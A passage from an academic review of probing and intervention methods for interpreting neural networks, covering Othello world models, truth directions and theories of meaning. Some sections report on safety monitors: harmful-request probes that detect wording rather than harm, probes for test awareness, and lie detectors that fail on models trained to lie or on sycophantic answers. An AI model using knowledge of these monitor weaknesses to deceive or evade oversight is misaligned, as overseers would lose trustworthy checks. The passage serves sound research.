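Probes could find the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for guessing, yet erasing this information did not harm word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the last layer. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the effect of removal.

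Six properties are too few to establish much about correlation. The effects in the table are also hard to compare, because the damage increases without exception with the number of directions erased, and BERT has only 768 directions in that layer. For grammatical relations, erasing random directions did nearly as much harm as erasing the relevant ones. The results for phrase boundaries are more convincing, because few directions were erased and even a small effect should have been visible.

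*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) confirms that the original method was imprecise. In two of the three cases it examined, erasing random directions did more damage than the original method. Two newer removal methods passed this check. Removing a property therefore remains a viable way to test whether a model uses it, but the original figures do not reliably measure how much BERT depends on each property.

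### When the data change

Recent work applies probes to larger language models, often to detect something a developer wants to monitor. These probes can be nearly perfect on examples like those in their training data but useless on others.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, studied probes that detect harmful requests in open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the datasets they were trained on. But one probe, on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, recognised only 0.5% of the harmful requests in another dataset.

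To find out what the probes were responding to, the researchers made harmful requests harmless while keeping their form, changing "How to make a bomb", for example, to "How to make a bread". The probes still classified between 63% and 92% of the rewritten requests as harmful. When the researchers rephrased the harmless requests in a different style, the probes mostly classified them correctly. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases had done nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets.

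Wang and colleagues conclude that such probes detect wording rather than harmfulness. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the models lack information about harm. In the training data, harmful requests differed from harmless ones in both style and content, so a probe could succeed by using either difference. Similarly, if a frog's pond contains no pellets, nothing there distinguishes "fly" from "small dark thing".

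A probe can also fail on new data when the information is still there. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict how reliable a model's answers were, and scored them on a scale where 1 is ideal and 0 is chance. For short answers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, one of the better probes scored 0.63 on familiar data, 0.46 when trained on a mixture of other datasets, and 0.32 when trained on a single dataset for a different task. The probability that the model assigned to its own answer, which needs no probe, scored 0.57 throughout.

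Linear probes still worked when Stacey and colleagues trained and tested them on each dataset separately, so the information was still present, but its relation to the activations had changed between datasets. The network's later layers have the same weights for every dataset, so a probe direction that works for only one dataset is unlikely to be all that those layers use.

Probes hold up under some changes in the data but not others. *Legible Failures* (2026) reports on probes for errors in which a model mixes up which items in a prompt go together. Without retraining, the probes remained better than the model's own confidence at identifying these errors in all six models tested when the vocabulary, the irrelevant text or the amount of interfering material changed. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and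 Calixto (2026) found that probes for true and false medical statements mostly transferred within medicine but failed on some other datasets. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that long texts and conversations with many turns also cause problems for probes.

A probe's results can depend more on how the researcher words the prompts than on the model. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined probes meant to show whether a model registers that it is being tested. To build one, a researcher subtracts a model's average activations on ordinary prompts from its average on prompts that announce a test. The result is a direction, and the model's score measures how well the direction separates new examples of the two kinds. Noël tested four models of different sizes on identical tasks presented with 36 combinations of wording. Larger models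 scored higher with some wordings and lower with others. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether this kind of awareness increases with size, and both results fell within the range Noël obtained just by changing the wording.

Simple baselines remain useful for testing the largest claims. Researchers had decoded the locations of places and the dates of historical figures from the activations of Llama 2. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the analysis with fixed word vectors, much as Pimentel and colleagues had done for grammar. The vectors predicted 50 to 59% of the variation in location and 42 to 57% of the variation in year of death. Llama 2's activations predicted around 90%, but only the difference can be evidence of anything beyond fixed associations between words.

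### What a simple probe tests

The best argument for probes is like the one for linear decoders in neuroscience, but stronger. A neuron only approximately takes a weighted sum of its inputs, whereas the next layer of an artificial network starts by taking weighted sums of the activations, or of a rescaled version of them. Restricting a probe to weighted sums is therefore a hypothesis about what information later layers can extract, or which information is usable in Baker and colleagues' sense. Pimentel and colleagues accept that this may be the real advantage of simple probes. For example, a cipher preserves all the information in a sentence, but a linear probe would have trouble finding the verbs in the enciphered text.

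The hypothesis can be too strict, because later layers do more than take weighted sums and may be able to use information that a linear probe misses. When Hewitt and Liang used probes to predict from ELMo which word in a sentence depends on which, the simplest probe was 89.0% accurate and one with a hidden layer was 92.3% accurate. But the more powerful probe did just as well on random labels, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from ELMo.

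The hypothesis also concerns only the information that later layers could use, and the results for phrase boundaries suggest that they may not use it. Hu and colleagues compare such results with those of Grootswagers and colleagues on the human visual system.

If a developer attaches a probe to a model and blocks any request that the probe classifies as harmful, the blocking mechanism clearly uses the probe's information, which makes it a consumer in Millikan's sense. The mechanism does its job only when the blocked request really is harmful, so on her theory the probe's output means "harmful request", and that output is false when the probe flags "How to make a bread". This gives content only to the probe's output. Whether the activations it was trained on already meant anything of the kind depends on what the rest of the network does with them.

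## Changing a network's internal states to test what they represent

A researcher can test whether the rest of a network uses an activation by changing that activation and observing what happens to the output. This is easier in an artificial network than in a brain, because the researcher can set any activation to any value and run the same input again with everything else unchanged.

### Three ways to change an activation

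Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a small network that takes in a number and outputs the same number. It has three units, A, B and C, between its input and output. A and C copy the input, and B is always 0. The output is twice B's activation plus C's, and A has no connection to the output. For an input of 3, the activations are 3, 0 and 3, and the output is 2 × 0 + 3 = 3.

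Ablation removes a unit's contribution, usually by setting its activation to 0 or to its average. Activation patching replaces the unit's activation with its activation from another run. For example, a researcher runs the network on the input 5, stores a unit's activation, and inserts the stored value while the network processes the input 3. Steering adds a chosen amount to the activation.

| Unit | Activation for an input of 3 | Output after ablation | Output after patching from 5 | Output after adding 1 |
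|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

A probe could read the input equally well from units A and C, but only C passes it on. Steering unit B changes the output more than steering C does, even though B carries no information about the input. So a steering effect alone doesn't show that a state carries information about anything.

A researcher might run a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", store one component's activations, and insert them while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps retrieve the locations of landmarks. Researchers usually steer a language model by adding a direction, a list of numbers with one for each unit in a layer, to that layer's activations, so steering changes many units at once.

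### Harding's three conditions

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) combines interventions with probes to test whether a network represents a property of its input. Harding sets three conditions: the activations carry information about the property, the network uses that information to perform its task, and an activation can misrepresent the property.

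The test for information is a probe that predicts the property on new examples.

To test whether a network uses information about a property, the researcher removes that information and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Probes for that property should become less certain, and probes for other properties should be unaffected. If the network uses the information, its output should get worse in the respects that depend on the property. Suppose a model has to choose the verb after "the man with the children", and the researcher removes the information that the subject is singular. If the model originally gave "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%, both should move towards 50%. If it switched from "is" to "was" instead, the intervention probably disturbed something else.

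To test for misrepresentation, the researcher takes an input that the network misclassifies and changes the activation so that probes decode the correct label. In Harding's example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, moving the activation towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. Patching in an activation from another sentence would be a weaker test, since that activation might misrepresent the sentence it came from.

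Harding presents these tests as ideals that experiments can only approximate. To run them exactly, a researcher would need every probe that plausibly resembles the way later layers read the activation, and would have to check every other property. The erasure method that Elazar and colleagues applied to BERT closely approximates the test for use, but it can also destroy information about other properties.

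*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions much like the first two but rejects the one about misrepresentation. It argues that misrepresentation explains nothing on its own, so a test for whether a state is a representation needn't include it. Even if that is right, Harding's test is useful for checking whether a false internal state caused a particular mistake.

The test doesn't solve the disjunction problem, and Harding acknowledges that the three conditions do little to determine which content a state has. Suppose the frog's task is to catch flies and its cell fires at a pellet. Silencing the cell would prevent a useless snap, so the firing seems to misrepresent the pellet as a fly. But the cell either fires or doesn't, so silencing it also removes the information that something small and dark is there. Harding suggests that when we can't change the information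 about one property without changing the information about another, it may be indeterminate which of them the state represents. Harding also lets the researcher choose the task, and that choice determines which outputs count as better.

### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the discs' current colours, which may have changed several times.

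Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in a game of Othello from a list of earlier moves. Each move was a single token that named a square, and the network never received the rules or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising whole games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

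The researchers then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares in every layer, while a probe with a hidden layer misclassified 1.7% in the network's best layer. The same kind of probe misclassified 26% when trained on the activations of an untrained network, so most of its success depended on what the network had learned.

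To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited the board that the probe read:

1. They gave the network a partial game and chose a square whose disc they wanted to flip, for example from white to black.
2. In a middle layer, they adjusted the activations for the latest move until the probe read a black disc there.
3. They did the same in each later layer, because the next layer could otherwise restore the original disc using activations from earlier moves.
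4. They compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board.

If the edited board had eight legal moves, for example, the researchers took the network's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves in this set and the legal moves missing from it. In 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors after editing, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could produce the edited board, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The network had never seen a game that led to such a board, so its moves are hard to explain as memorised responses to familiar positions.

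Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role. They advise researchers who want to identify a component's role to state what operation it performs and work out which effects should and should not follow. The Othello edits come close to this. If later layers treat a certain pattern as a black disc on a certain square, changing the pattern should make particular moves legal and others illegal. The network's predictions changed in this way, whereas ablation might only have shown that its play got worse.

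The edits also produce misrepresentation in Baker and colleagues' strictest sense, because the altered state makes the network choose moves as though a disc had a different colour. Harding's test instead corrects a false state to see whether the output improves. The network makes only one illegal prediction in 10,000, so there are few natural mistakes to correct.

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. They labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the current player's point of view, instead of black or white. With these labels, a linear probe was up to 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for black and white. Because the players alternate, "mine" means black on one move and white on the next, so a fixed weighted sum of activations that identifies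 "mine" on every move cannot also identify black on every move.

Anybody who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other, so both describe the same information, but they differ in how easily a linear probe can extract it. The first linear probes failed because the researchers had chosen the wrong labels, not because the network lacked a simple code for the board.

The new labels also made editing simpler. To flip a disc, Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations in each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the direction for "empty" to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

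The network seems to choose moves by using its representation of the board together with other methods. In the second half of a game, it often had the right set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the first one where the probe could read the whole board correctly. This may be because shortcuts work better when few squares are empty, since most empty squares are then legal moves. But edits to the board representation still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors.

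### Later work on Othello

Later studies supported the finding of a linear board representation. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that one study found it even in transformers with a single layer and a single attention head, the part of a layer that brings in information from other tokens. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) describe another study, in which Lin and colleagues traced part of the mechanism. They found a neuron that fires after a move traps discs, updating the network's record of their colour.

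A network can predict legal moves well without treating the board consistently. Cao and colleagues report that Vafa and colleagues studied a network trained on real championship games instead of random ones. It could predict a move after one opening but reject the same move after a different opening that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal moves, most of its games became invalid.

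*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) takes the Othello experiments as support for the idea that language models learn the rules of a system instead of just memorising patterns. The edits support this idea for the network trained on random games. The championship network shows that good predictions aren't enough to establish it, so researchers should also check whether a network responds the same way to different histories that lead to the same state.

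Cao and colleagues used linear probes to look for the rules. The probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and could tell apart moves to an occupied square, moves that trap nothing and moves that would be legal only for the other player. Whether changing the corresponding activations would make the network break a particular rule is left to future work, so there is evidence that the network carries this information, but not yet that it uses it.

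### Compensation and misleading patches

Ablation can make a component look less important than it is. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that when researchers ablate attention heads in a language model, later components partly compensate, to a degree that varies with the input. The monkeys in Jeurissen's experiments recovered over hundreds of trials, but a network can compensate within a single run, without changing its weights. Suppose the three-unit network had a backup unit in a later layer that passed on A's copy of the input whenever C was inactive. Ablating C would then leave the output unchanged, even though C normally determines it.

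Patching can mislead in the opposite way, by making a component look involved when it isn't. This can happen when a researcher patches a direction that combines several units. In the three-unit network, consider the direction that combines A and B equally. Patching along it from an input of 5 into an input of 3 changes the activations from 3, 0 and 3 to 4, 1 and 3. The output is then 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched C. The patch uses A's information about the other input to change B, whose connection to the output the network never normally uses.

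Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model usually predicts "Mary". To do this it keeps track of which name came first. The researchers searched one layer for a direction that would make the model more likely to predict "John" when they patched in its value from a sentence with the names in the other order. Earlier work had found that the part of the layer they searched contributed little to the task.

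| What the researchers patched | Reduction in the preference for the correct name |
|---|---|
| All activations in that part of the layer | −8% |
| The direction they found there | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% |
| A direction in the layer's overall output | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

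A reduction above 100% means that, on average, the model came to prefer the wrong name. The researchers also removed from each direction the part that had no direct connection to the output of the component they were testing. The direction in the layer's overall output kept nearly all of its effect, but the misleading direction lost most of its effect because the removed part had supplied most of the information. Researchers can use the same test to check a successful patch.

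Makelov and colleagues point out that, in the three-unit case, we could describe the hidden layer with different axes, so that the combination of A and B takes the role of C. Whether C counts as the real route therefore depends partly on the choice of axes. In GPT-2, a similar redescription would have to mix activations from different components of the model, which makes it much less natural.

### Fitting an algorithm to a network

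*Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes a general theory for testing explanations that have several steps. On this theory, an algorithm correctly describes a network if we can match the network's activations with the algorithm's variables so that changing an activation has the same effect as changing the matching variable.

Suppose a network receives four items, W, X, Y and Z, and should answer "yes" if W matches X and Y matches Z, or if neither pair matches. One possible algorithm first records whether W matches X, then uses this record with Y and Z to produce the answer. To test whether the network uses this algorithm, a researcher runs it on an input where both pairs match, then replaces the activations that supposedly hold the record with those from a run where W and X differ. If the network uses the algorithm, its answer should change from "yes" to "no". The proportion of such swaps that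 give the predicted answer is called interchange intervention accuracy.

The record may be spread over many units, so researchers train a map to find it. Most have used only linear maps, but the theory doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can perfectly match any algorithm to any network that solves the same task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible answer.

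Under these assumptions, a powerful enough map can in effect recover the whole input from the activations, compute the output the algorithm would give after a swap, and insert activations that produce that output. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Powerful probes raise the same problem.

The experiments also covered networks that couldn't do the task, which the proof did not. Sutter and colleagues used language models with random weights and a task like the one about Mary and John. With powerful maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%, but it was low when they tested the maps on names that hadn't appeared in training. Accuracy with linear maps also followed the model's own performance more closely as the model learned the task. They say this makes it tempting to favour linear maps, but they can't formally justify the preference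 and recommend choosing the kind of map case by case.

This result undermines the Othello edits less. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to make the swaps produce the predicted answers, whereas the Othello probes were trained only to decode the board state. Edits based on these probes still changed the moves correctly, even for impossible boards, which is much stronger evidence about the network.

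### Which directions to test

In all these experiments, the researcher chooses a property or an algorithm in advance. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without researchers first specifying what they should stand for. It is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations by adding a few directions from a large dictionary. Its training penalises both inaccurate reconstructions and the use of many directions at once. Researchers then label a direction, for example as "Einstein", based on the texts that activate it. Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would reveal the original network's own basic units.

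In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes for the same model. Larger dictionaries contained some directions that smaller ones lacked, and adding these to a smaller dictionary made its reconstructions more accurate, which showed that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

Other directions in the larger dictionaries seemed to combine several from the smaller ones, which the training penalty helps to explain. Suppose a network encodes three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six directions can describe a blue square by adding "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine directions can have one for every combination, and needs only one of them for a blue square. Because the penalty favours using fewer directions at a time, training can produce a "blue square" direction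 even if the network encodes colour and shape separately.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions found by the first. It broke the direction for "Einstein" down into directions for scientists, Germany, famous people and words starting with a capital E, among others. These breakdowns are approximate, since the second autoencoder explained about 55% of the variation in the first one's directions. Hu and colleagues cite a related finding that autoencoders trained from different random starting points can find different individual directions, although the larger spaces those directions span are similar.

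Successful steering doesn't show which dictionary is right, because adding "blue square" may have the same effect as adding "blue" and "square" together. This resembles the partition problem in signalling games, where a signal's content depends on how the modeller divides up the possible states. An experimenter could get more evidence by adding "blue" alone to activations for circles and for squares. If later layers use colour separately from shape, the addition should have the same effect on how the network uses colour in both cases.

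## Whether a language model's states are about text or about the world

Suppose a probe can detect from a language model's activations whether a text is about Paris, and editing those activations makes the model write about Rome instead. The activations then carry information that the model uses, but neither result shows whether they represent the city, the word "Paris" or what people write about Paris.

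If the same state also occurs when the model processes text about Paris, Texas, the disjunction problem arises, because the state might misrepresent the Texan town as the French capital or might just mean "a place called Paris". The distality problem, whether the state represents the city or the words about it, is even harder. The French city affects what people write, their texts shape the model's weights during training, and the words of a prompt then produce the activations. Once the weights and the prompt are fixed, the city makes no further difference to the state, so a theory on which a state represents its best-correlated cause implies that this one represents the words. Replacing the state with the one for Rome doesn't settle the question, because the model would write about Rome whether its states represent cities or words.

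Truth is a good test case because whether "Paris is in France" is true depends on where Paris is as well as on what the words mean. If a model has an internal state that marks statements as true or false, and the model uses that state, the state seems to be about more than text.

### Finding a direction for truth

The most direct method is to train a probe on labelled statements. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used true and false statements on six topics, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on Meta's LLaMA 30b and added a topic. They read the activations near the end of each statement, because each word in such a model receives information only from earlier words. Their probes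 were 69% to 97% accurate, depending on the topic and the layer.

Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels. It uses pairs that consist of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻. The probe gives each a number p between 0 and 1, and training minimises the average of this quantity:

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min[p(x⁺), p(x⁻)]²

The first part penalises a probe whose two numbers don't add up to 1. The second penalises low confidence. A probe that gives 0.5 to both statements has a penalty of 0.25, while one that gives 0.99 and 0.01 has a penalty of 0.0001. The formula has no term for truth and doesn't determine which end of the scale stands for it.

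In the original tests, these probes were often more than 80% accurate and did slightly better than the models' own answers. Accuracy was only 62.1% for GPT-J, the one model in the study that predicts each word only from earlier ones, as most current language models do.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) subtracted a model's average activations for false statements from its average for true ones, which gives a direction from "false" to "true". They also asked a model whether a statement was true and shifted its activations along this direction, which could make it treat false statements as true and true ones as false. So there is evidence both that these directions carry information and that models use them.

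### What the direction might track instead

Levinstein and Herrmann tested their probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges in the table cover three late layers of the model.

| Topic | Original statements | Negations, none in training | Negations, some in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

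About half of the negated statements were true, so the probes in the middle column mostly did worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" would have done worse still, because it would be right about a negation only when it was wrong about the original, which was about 18% of the time for scientific facts. The probes in the last column were trained on the original version of every test statement, along with negations from the other topic, and still did badly.

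The method of Burns and colleagues failed in a different way. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied it to the same kinds of sentence, the penalty was low but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In the last layer, the probe gave statements without "not" an average score of 0.968 and statements with it an average of 0.035. It had learned to detect the word "not", which satisfies the formula almost perfectly.

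Better training sentences might fix both failures, but Levinstein and Herrmann also raise a problem of principle. Researchers can label a statement only if they are sure whether it is true. Among such statements, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being commonly believed, easy to verify online or accepted by scientists. A probe could respond to any of these properties and still get nearly every label right.

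They argue that logical consistency can't single out truth either. For any property, the probability that a statement is true and has the property, plus the probability that it is false or lacks the property, is 1. This is correct, but it doesn't quite fit Burns's method, which compares a statement with its negation. If a statement is true but few people believe it, neither the statement nor its negation is both true and commonly believed. A probe for that combination would give both a low number, and the formula would penalise the probe.

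The argument works better for the simpler property "believed by most people". When most people take a side, they believe either the statement or its negation. A probe for common belief would therefore pass the consistency test no matter how often most people were wrong.

### Test sets that separate the candidates

To find out which property a direction tracks, a researcher needs statements for which the candidates give different answers.

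| Statement | True? | Often written? | Would most people believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No | Yes |
| People use only 10% of their brains | No | Yes | Many would |
| A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury | Yes | Rarely | Probably not |
| 48,391 × 7 = 338,737 | Yes | No | Not without working it out |

The second row shows the limits of the negation test. People rarely write that Paris is not in Japan, but they believe it. Negations can therefore distinguish truth from what people often write, but not from what they believe.

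Newer results suggest that models have directions that separate true statements from false ones even when the statements are negated. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on such facts from layer 4. In layers 4 to 10, however, they almost always ranked true negations as false and false negations as true. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both simple facts and negations. Perhaps the early layers encode the association between "Paris" and "France", and "not" takes effect only later.

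Wording alone doesn't explain the success of the better probes. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's results with those of a classifier that used only the words and short phrases in each statement. After training on comparisons between numbers, this classifier was 49% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, while probes on two models were 97% accurate. The probes could still be detecting what people commonly believe, because people who know Spanish believe the correct translations.

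The third and fourth rows of the table address that possibility. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test that gives a model examples that are obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". The test then presents surprising truths, including the one about Mercury, and common misconceptions. A model that has learned to go by what sounds true will do badly on these. During pre-training, models switched back and forth between going by what sounds true and going by what is true, instead of steadily improving. This test examines a model's answers, but researchers could split statements in the same way to train and test a probe.

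A further test would use arithmetic statements that nobody has written down. A direction that correctly separated the true ones from the false ones could not be tracking how often people assert or believe them, though it might still track what follows from things people have written.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and tested eight existing probes on 8,916 of the models' responses. Many probes failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, especially when the researchers compared correct and incorrect answers from the same character. Some of the probes' earlier success may therefore have come from detecting the kind of prompt rather than the falsehood.

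*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes transferred well between most kinds of truth, including definitions, empirical facts and logic, but failed on sycophantic lying, where a model says what the user wants to hear. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked well on all of them. The paper concludes that models have both general and specialised truth directions, which makes it harder to say that a model has one state that means "true".

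Another candidate is the model's own acceptance of a statement. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, as judged from their written reasoning. Detectors that used activations or word probabilities did much worse on these models than on models told to lie. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

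*Social Priors* (2026) describes a design that could separate acceptance from truth more cleanly. Each model learns to accept one of four rival descriptions of the world, and the researchers use a single truth direction to score sentences in all of them. The same sentence fits what one model accepts and conflicts with what another accepts, so a difference between the two models' scores can't come from the sentence's wording or its actual truth.

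### Standards for attributing a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for treating a state as a belief. Each is a matter of degree:

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right on settled questions that the model should be able to answer.
- Coherence: it gives consistent answers when we rephrase, negate or combine statements.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works for cities, numbers and other subjects.
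- Use: the model relies on it in the way that a belief should guide behaviour.

In their example of use, a model advises somebody who is going out in the rain and could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If the researcher shifts the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", the model should recommend the newspaper. This test is more demanding than asking the model whether the statement is true, because the changed belief has to combine with other information.

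The standards resemble Harding's conditions, but Herrmann and Levinstein consider a separate condition about misrepresentation redundant, because a state that marks statements as true or false can mark one wrongly.

They also require accuracy instead of reasonableness, although a model trained on misleading text might reasonably have many false beliefs. They choose accuracy because researchers can check whether a statement is true more easily than whether a model had good grounds to accept it, and because true beliefs do more to explain a model's success.

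A state could meet all the standards and still represent "believed by most people" rather than "true". Such a state would be accurate on settled questions, reasonably coherent and uniform across subjects, and a model that predicts human writing would have plenty of use for it. Applying the standards therefore requires test sets like those above, and testing use requires tasks that a model would fail by following common belief.

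### Can text connect a model to the world?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system can't learn meaning from linguistic form alone. They imagined a highly intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two people on separate islands. It learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and replies to one person in the other's place. The octopus has never seen a coconut, so its signals about coconuts seem to have meaning only for the person who reads them.

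Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when somebody asked how to build a coconut catapult. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that language models now give plausible answers to such questions. But plausible answers don't settle whether a model's states are about the world, since we can ask whether even a perfect imitator's signals are about coconuts.

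Goldstein and Levinstein reject another argument, that language models can't represent the world because their training only rewards predicting the next word. Levinstein and Herrmann also reject it, comparing training with evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but humans came to track truth in some areas because doing so helped them reproduce. Similarly, tracking facts could help a model predict words.

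Coelho Mollo and Millière use a version of teleosemantics which says that a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and selection or training kept it because it does so. They think human writing supplies the causal connection between a language model's states and the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and learned about it from others, yet their thoughts are about uranium. A language model also gets its information about uranium from people, but unlike a person, it gets all its information this way.

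*Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) describes several rival positions. On one, a word's meaning for a model is the role the word plays, for example in the inferences that connect "car" with "vehicle". This allows a word to have meaning without reference, which suits terms such as "tree spirit" that stand for nothing real, but it doesn't connect the word "Paris" with the city.

Another view is that a model's states refer to things because their structure matches that of the world. For example, researchers gave GPT-3 a few colour names and their numerical codes, and it could work out the codes for other names. Researchers have also matched words in different languages without a dictionary by comparing how each language's word vectors are arranged. Isaac's evidence from word statistics concerned only relations among words, but these results show that such relations can match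 something outside a single language.

An old objection is that structural matches are too easy to find, because we can always choose relations that make two sets of things correspond. Søgaard replies that the distances between a model's vectors are fixed, so a close match is not trivial. But most of the evidence is for matches between vectors and other representations, such as those of another language or a vision model. Søgaard calls this "weak" reference. Such matches don't explain what makes those other representations about the world.

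A third position holds that a word refers through a chain of use, as a name does when people pass it on from whoever first gave it. Søgaard thinks this is too permissive on its own, because a model that had learned only that a capital letter often follows a full stop would belong to the same chain. He thinks both structure and external connections contribute.

Cojocariu (2026) rejects the whole approach in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, arguing that only organisms with concerns of their own can be connected to the world in the relevant way.

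### What each stage of training could add

For accounts based on function, what matters is what training rewarded. Coelho Mollo and Millière's discussion suggests a different answer for each stage:

| Stage | What training rewards | Function a state could acquire |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Predicting the next token of existing text | Tracking what the text will say and, in limited domains, the situation it describes |
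| Instruction tuning | Responses that follow an instruction | Tracking whatever the instruction's success depends on |
| Preference tuning | Responses that people rate highly | Tracking facts, if the ratings depend on accuracy |

Pre-training might give a language model states that are about the world, because many different sentences can describe one situation, and tracking the situation is more efficient than memorising the sentences. The main example is the Othello network's record of the board. The argument is only tentative, since few kinds of text follow from a situation as strictly as a list of legal moves does.

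They consider preference tuning the clearest case, but it has a version of the distality problem. Raters can reward only what they take to be true, so training favours states that track the raters' opinions, and these track the facts only to the extent that the raters are well informed. On an account like Neander's, the content of such states might be the nearer property, which is the raters' opinion. Sycophancy shows that tracking opinion and tracking the facts can diverge in practice.

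The problem is smaller when the reward depends directly on an outcome, such as whether a program runs. In a later summary of their view, Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of robots whose training rewards successful action.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that preference tuning is too minor a part of training to decide whether a model's states refer to anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that tuning only has to introduce a standard that depends on the world, not explain the model's abilities. They add that even very simple animals can have states with content.

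Coelho Mollo and Millière's account has an odd consequence, much like the case of Swampman. If pre-training alone happened to give one model the same weights that another acquired through both pre-training and preference tuning, some states in the second model would refer to things, while identical states in the first would not. They accept this. Søgaard finds it absurd, because people constantly copy models, and identical files could then differ in meaning depending on their origin.

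*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes to base functions on how people use a model instead. If people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, a state has the function of tracking facts if it contributes to the answers by tracking them. The state can have this function even if nobody knows about it. Similarly, Roman builders wanted concrete that would survive in seawater, and minerals they knew nothing about had the function of making it durable.

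This proposal suits researchers who want to know why a model fails at its current task. But identical copies of a model could differ in content if people used them differently. Like Egan's gloss, the proposal can't explain the content of people's own thoughts, and it implies that a model's states have no meaning independently of people.

### False text and false states

Suppose a model reads a blog by someone who thinks the Earth is flat and correctly predicts "flat" after "The Earth is". Whether the model also misrepresents the Earth depends on its internal states. Assume one of them has the function of tracking the Earth's actual shape.

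| Task | What the state indicates | Output | What is false? |
|---|---|---|---|
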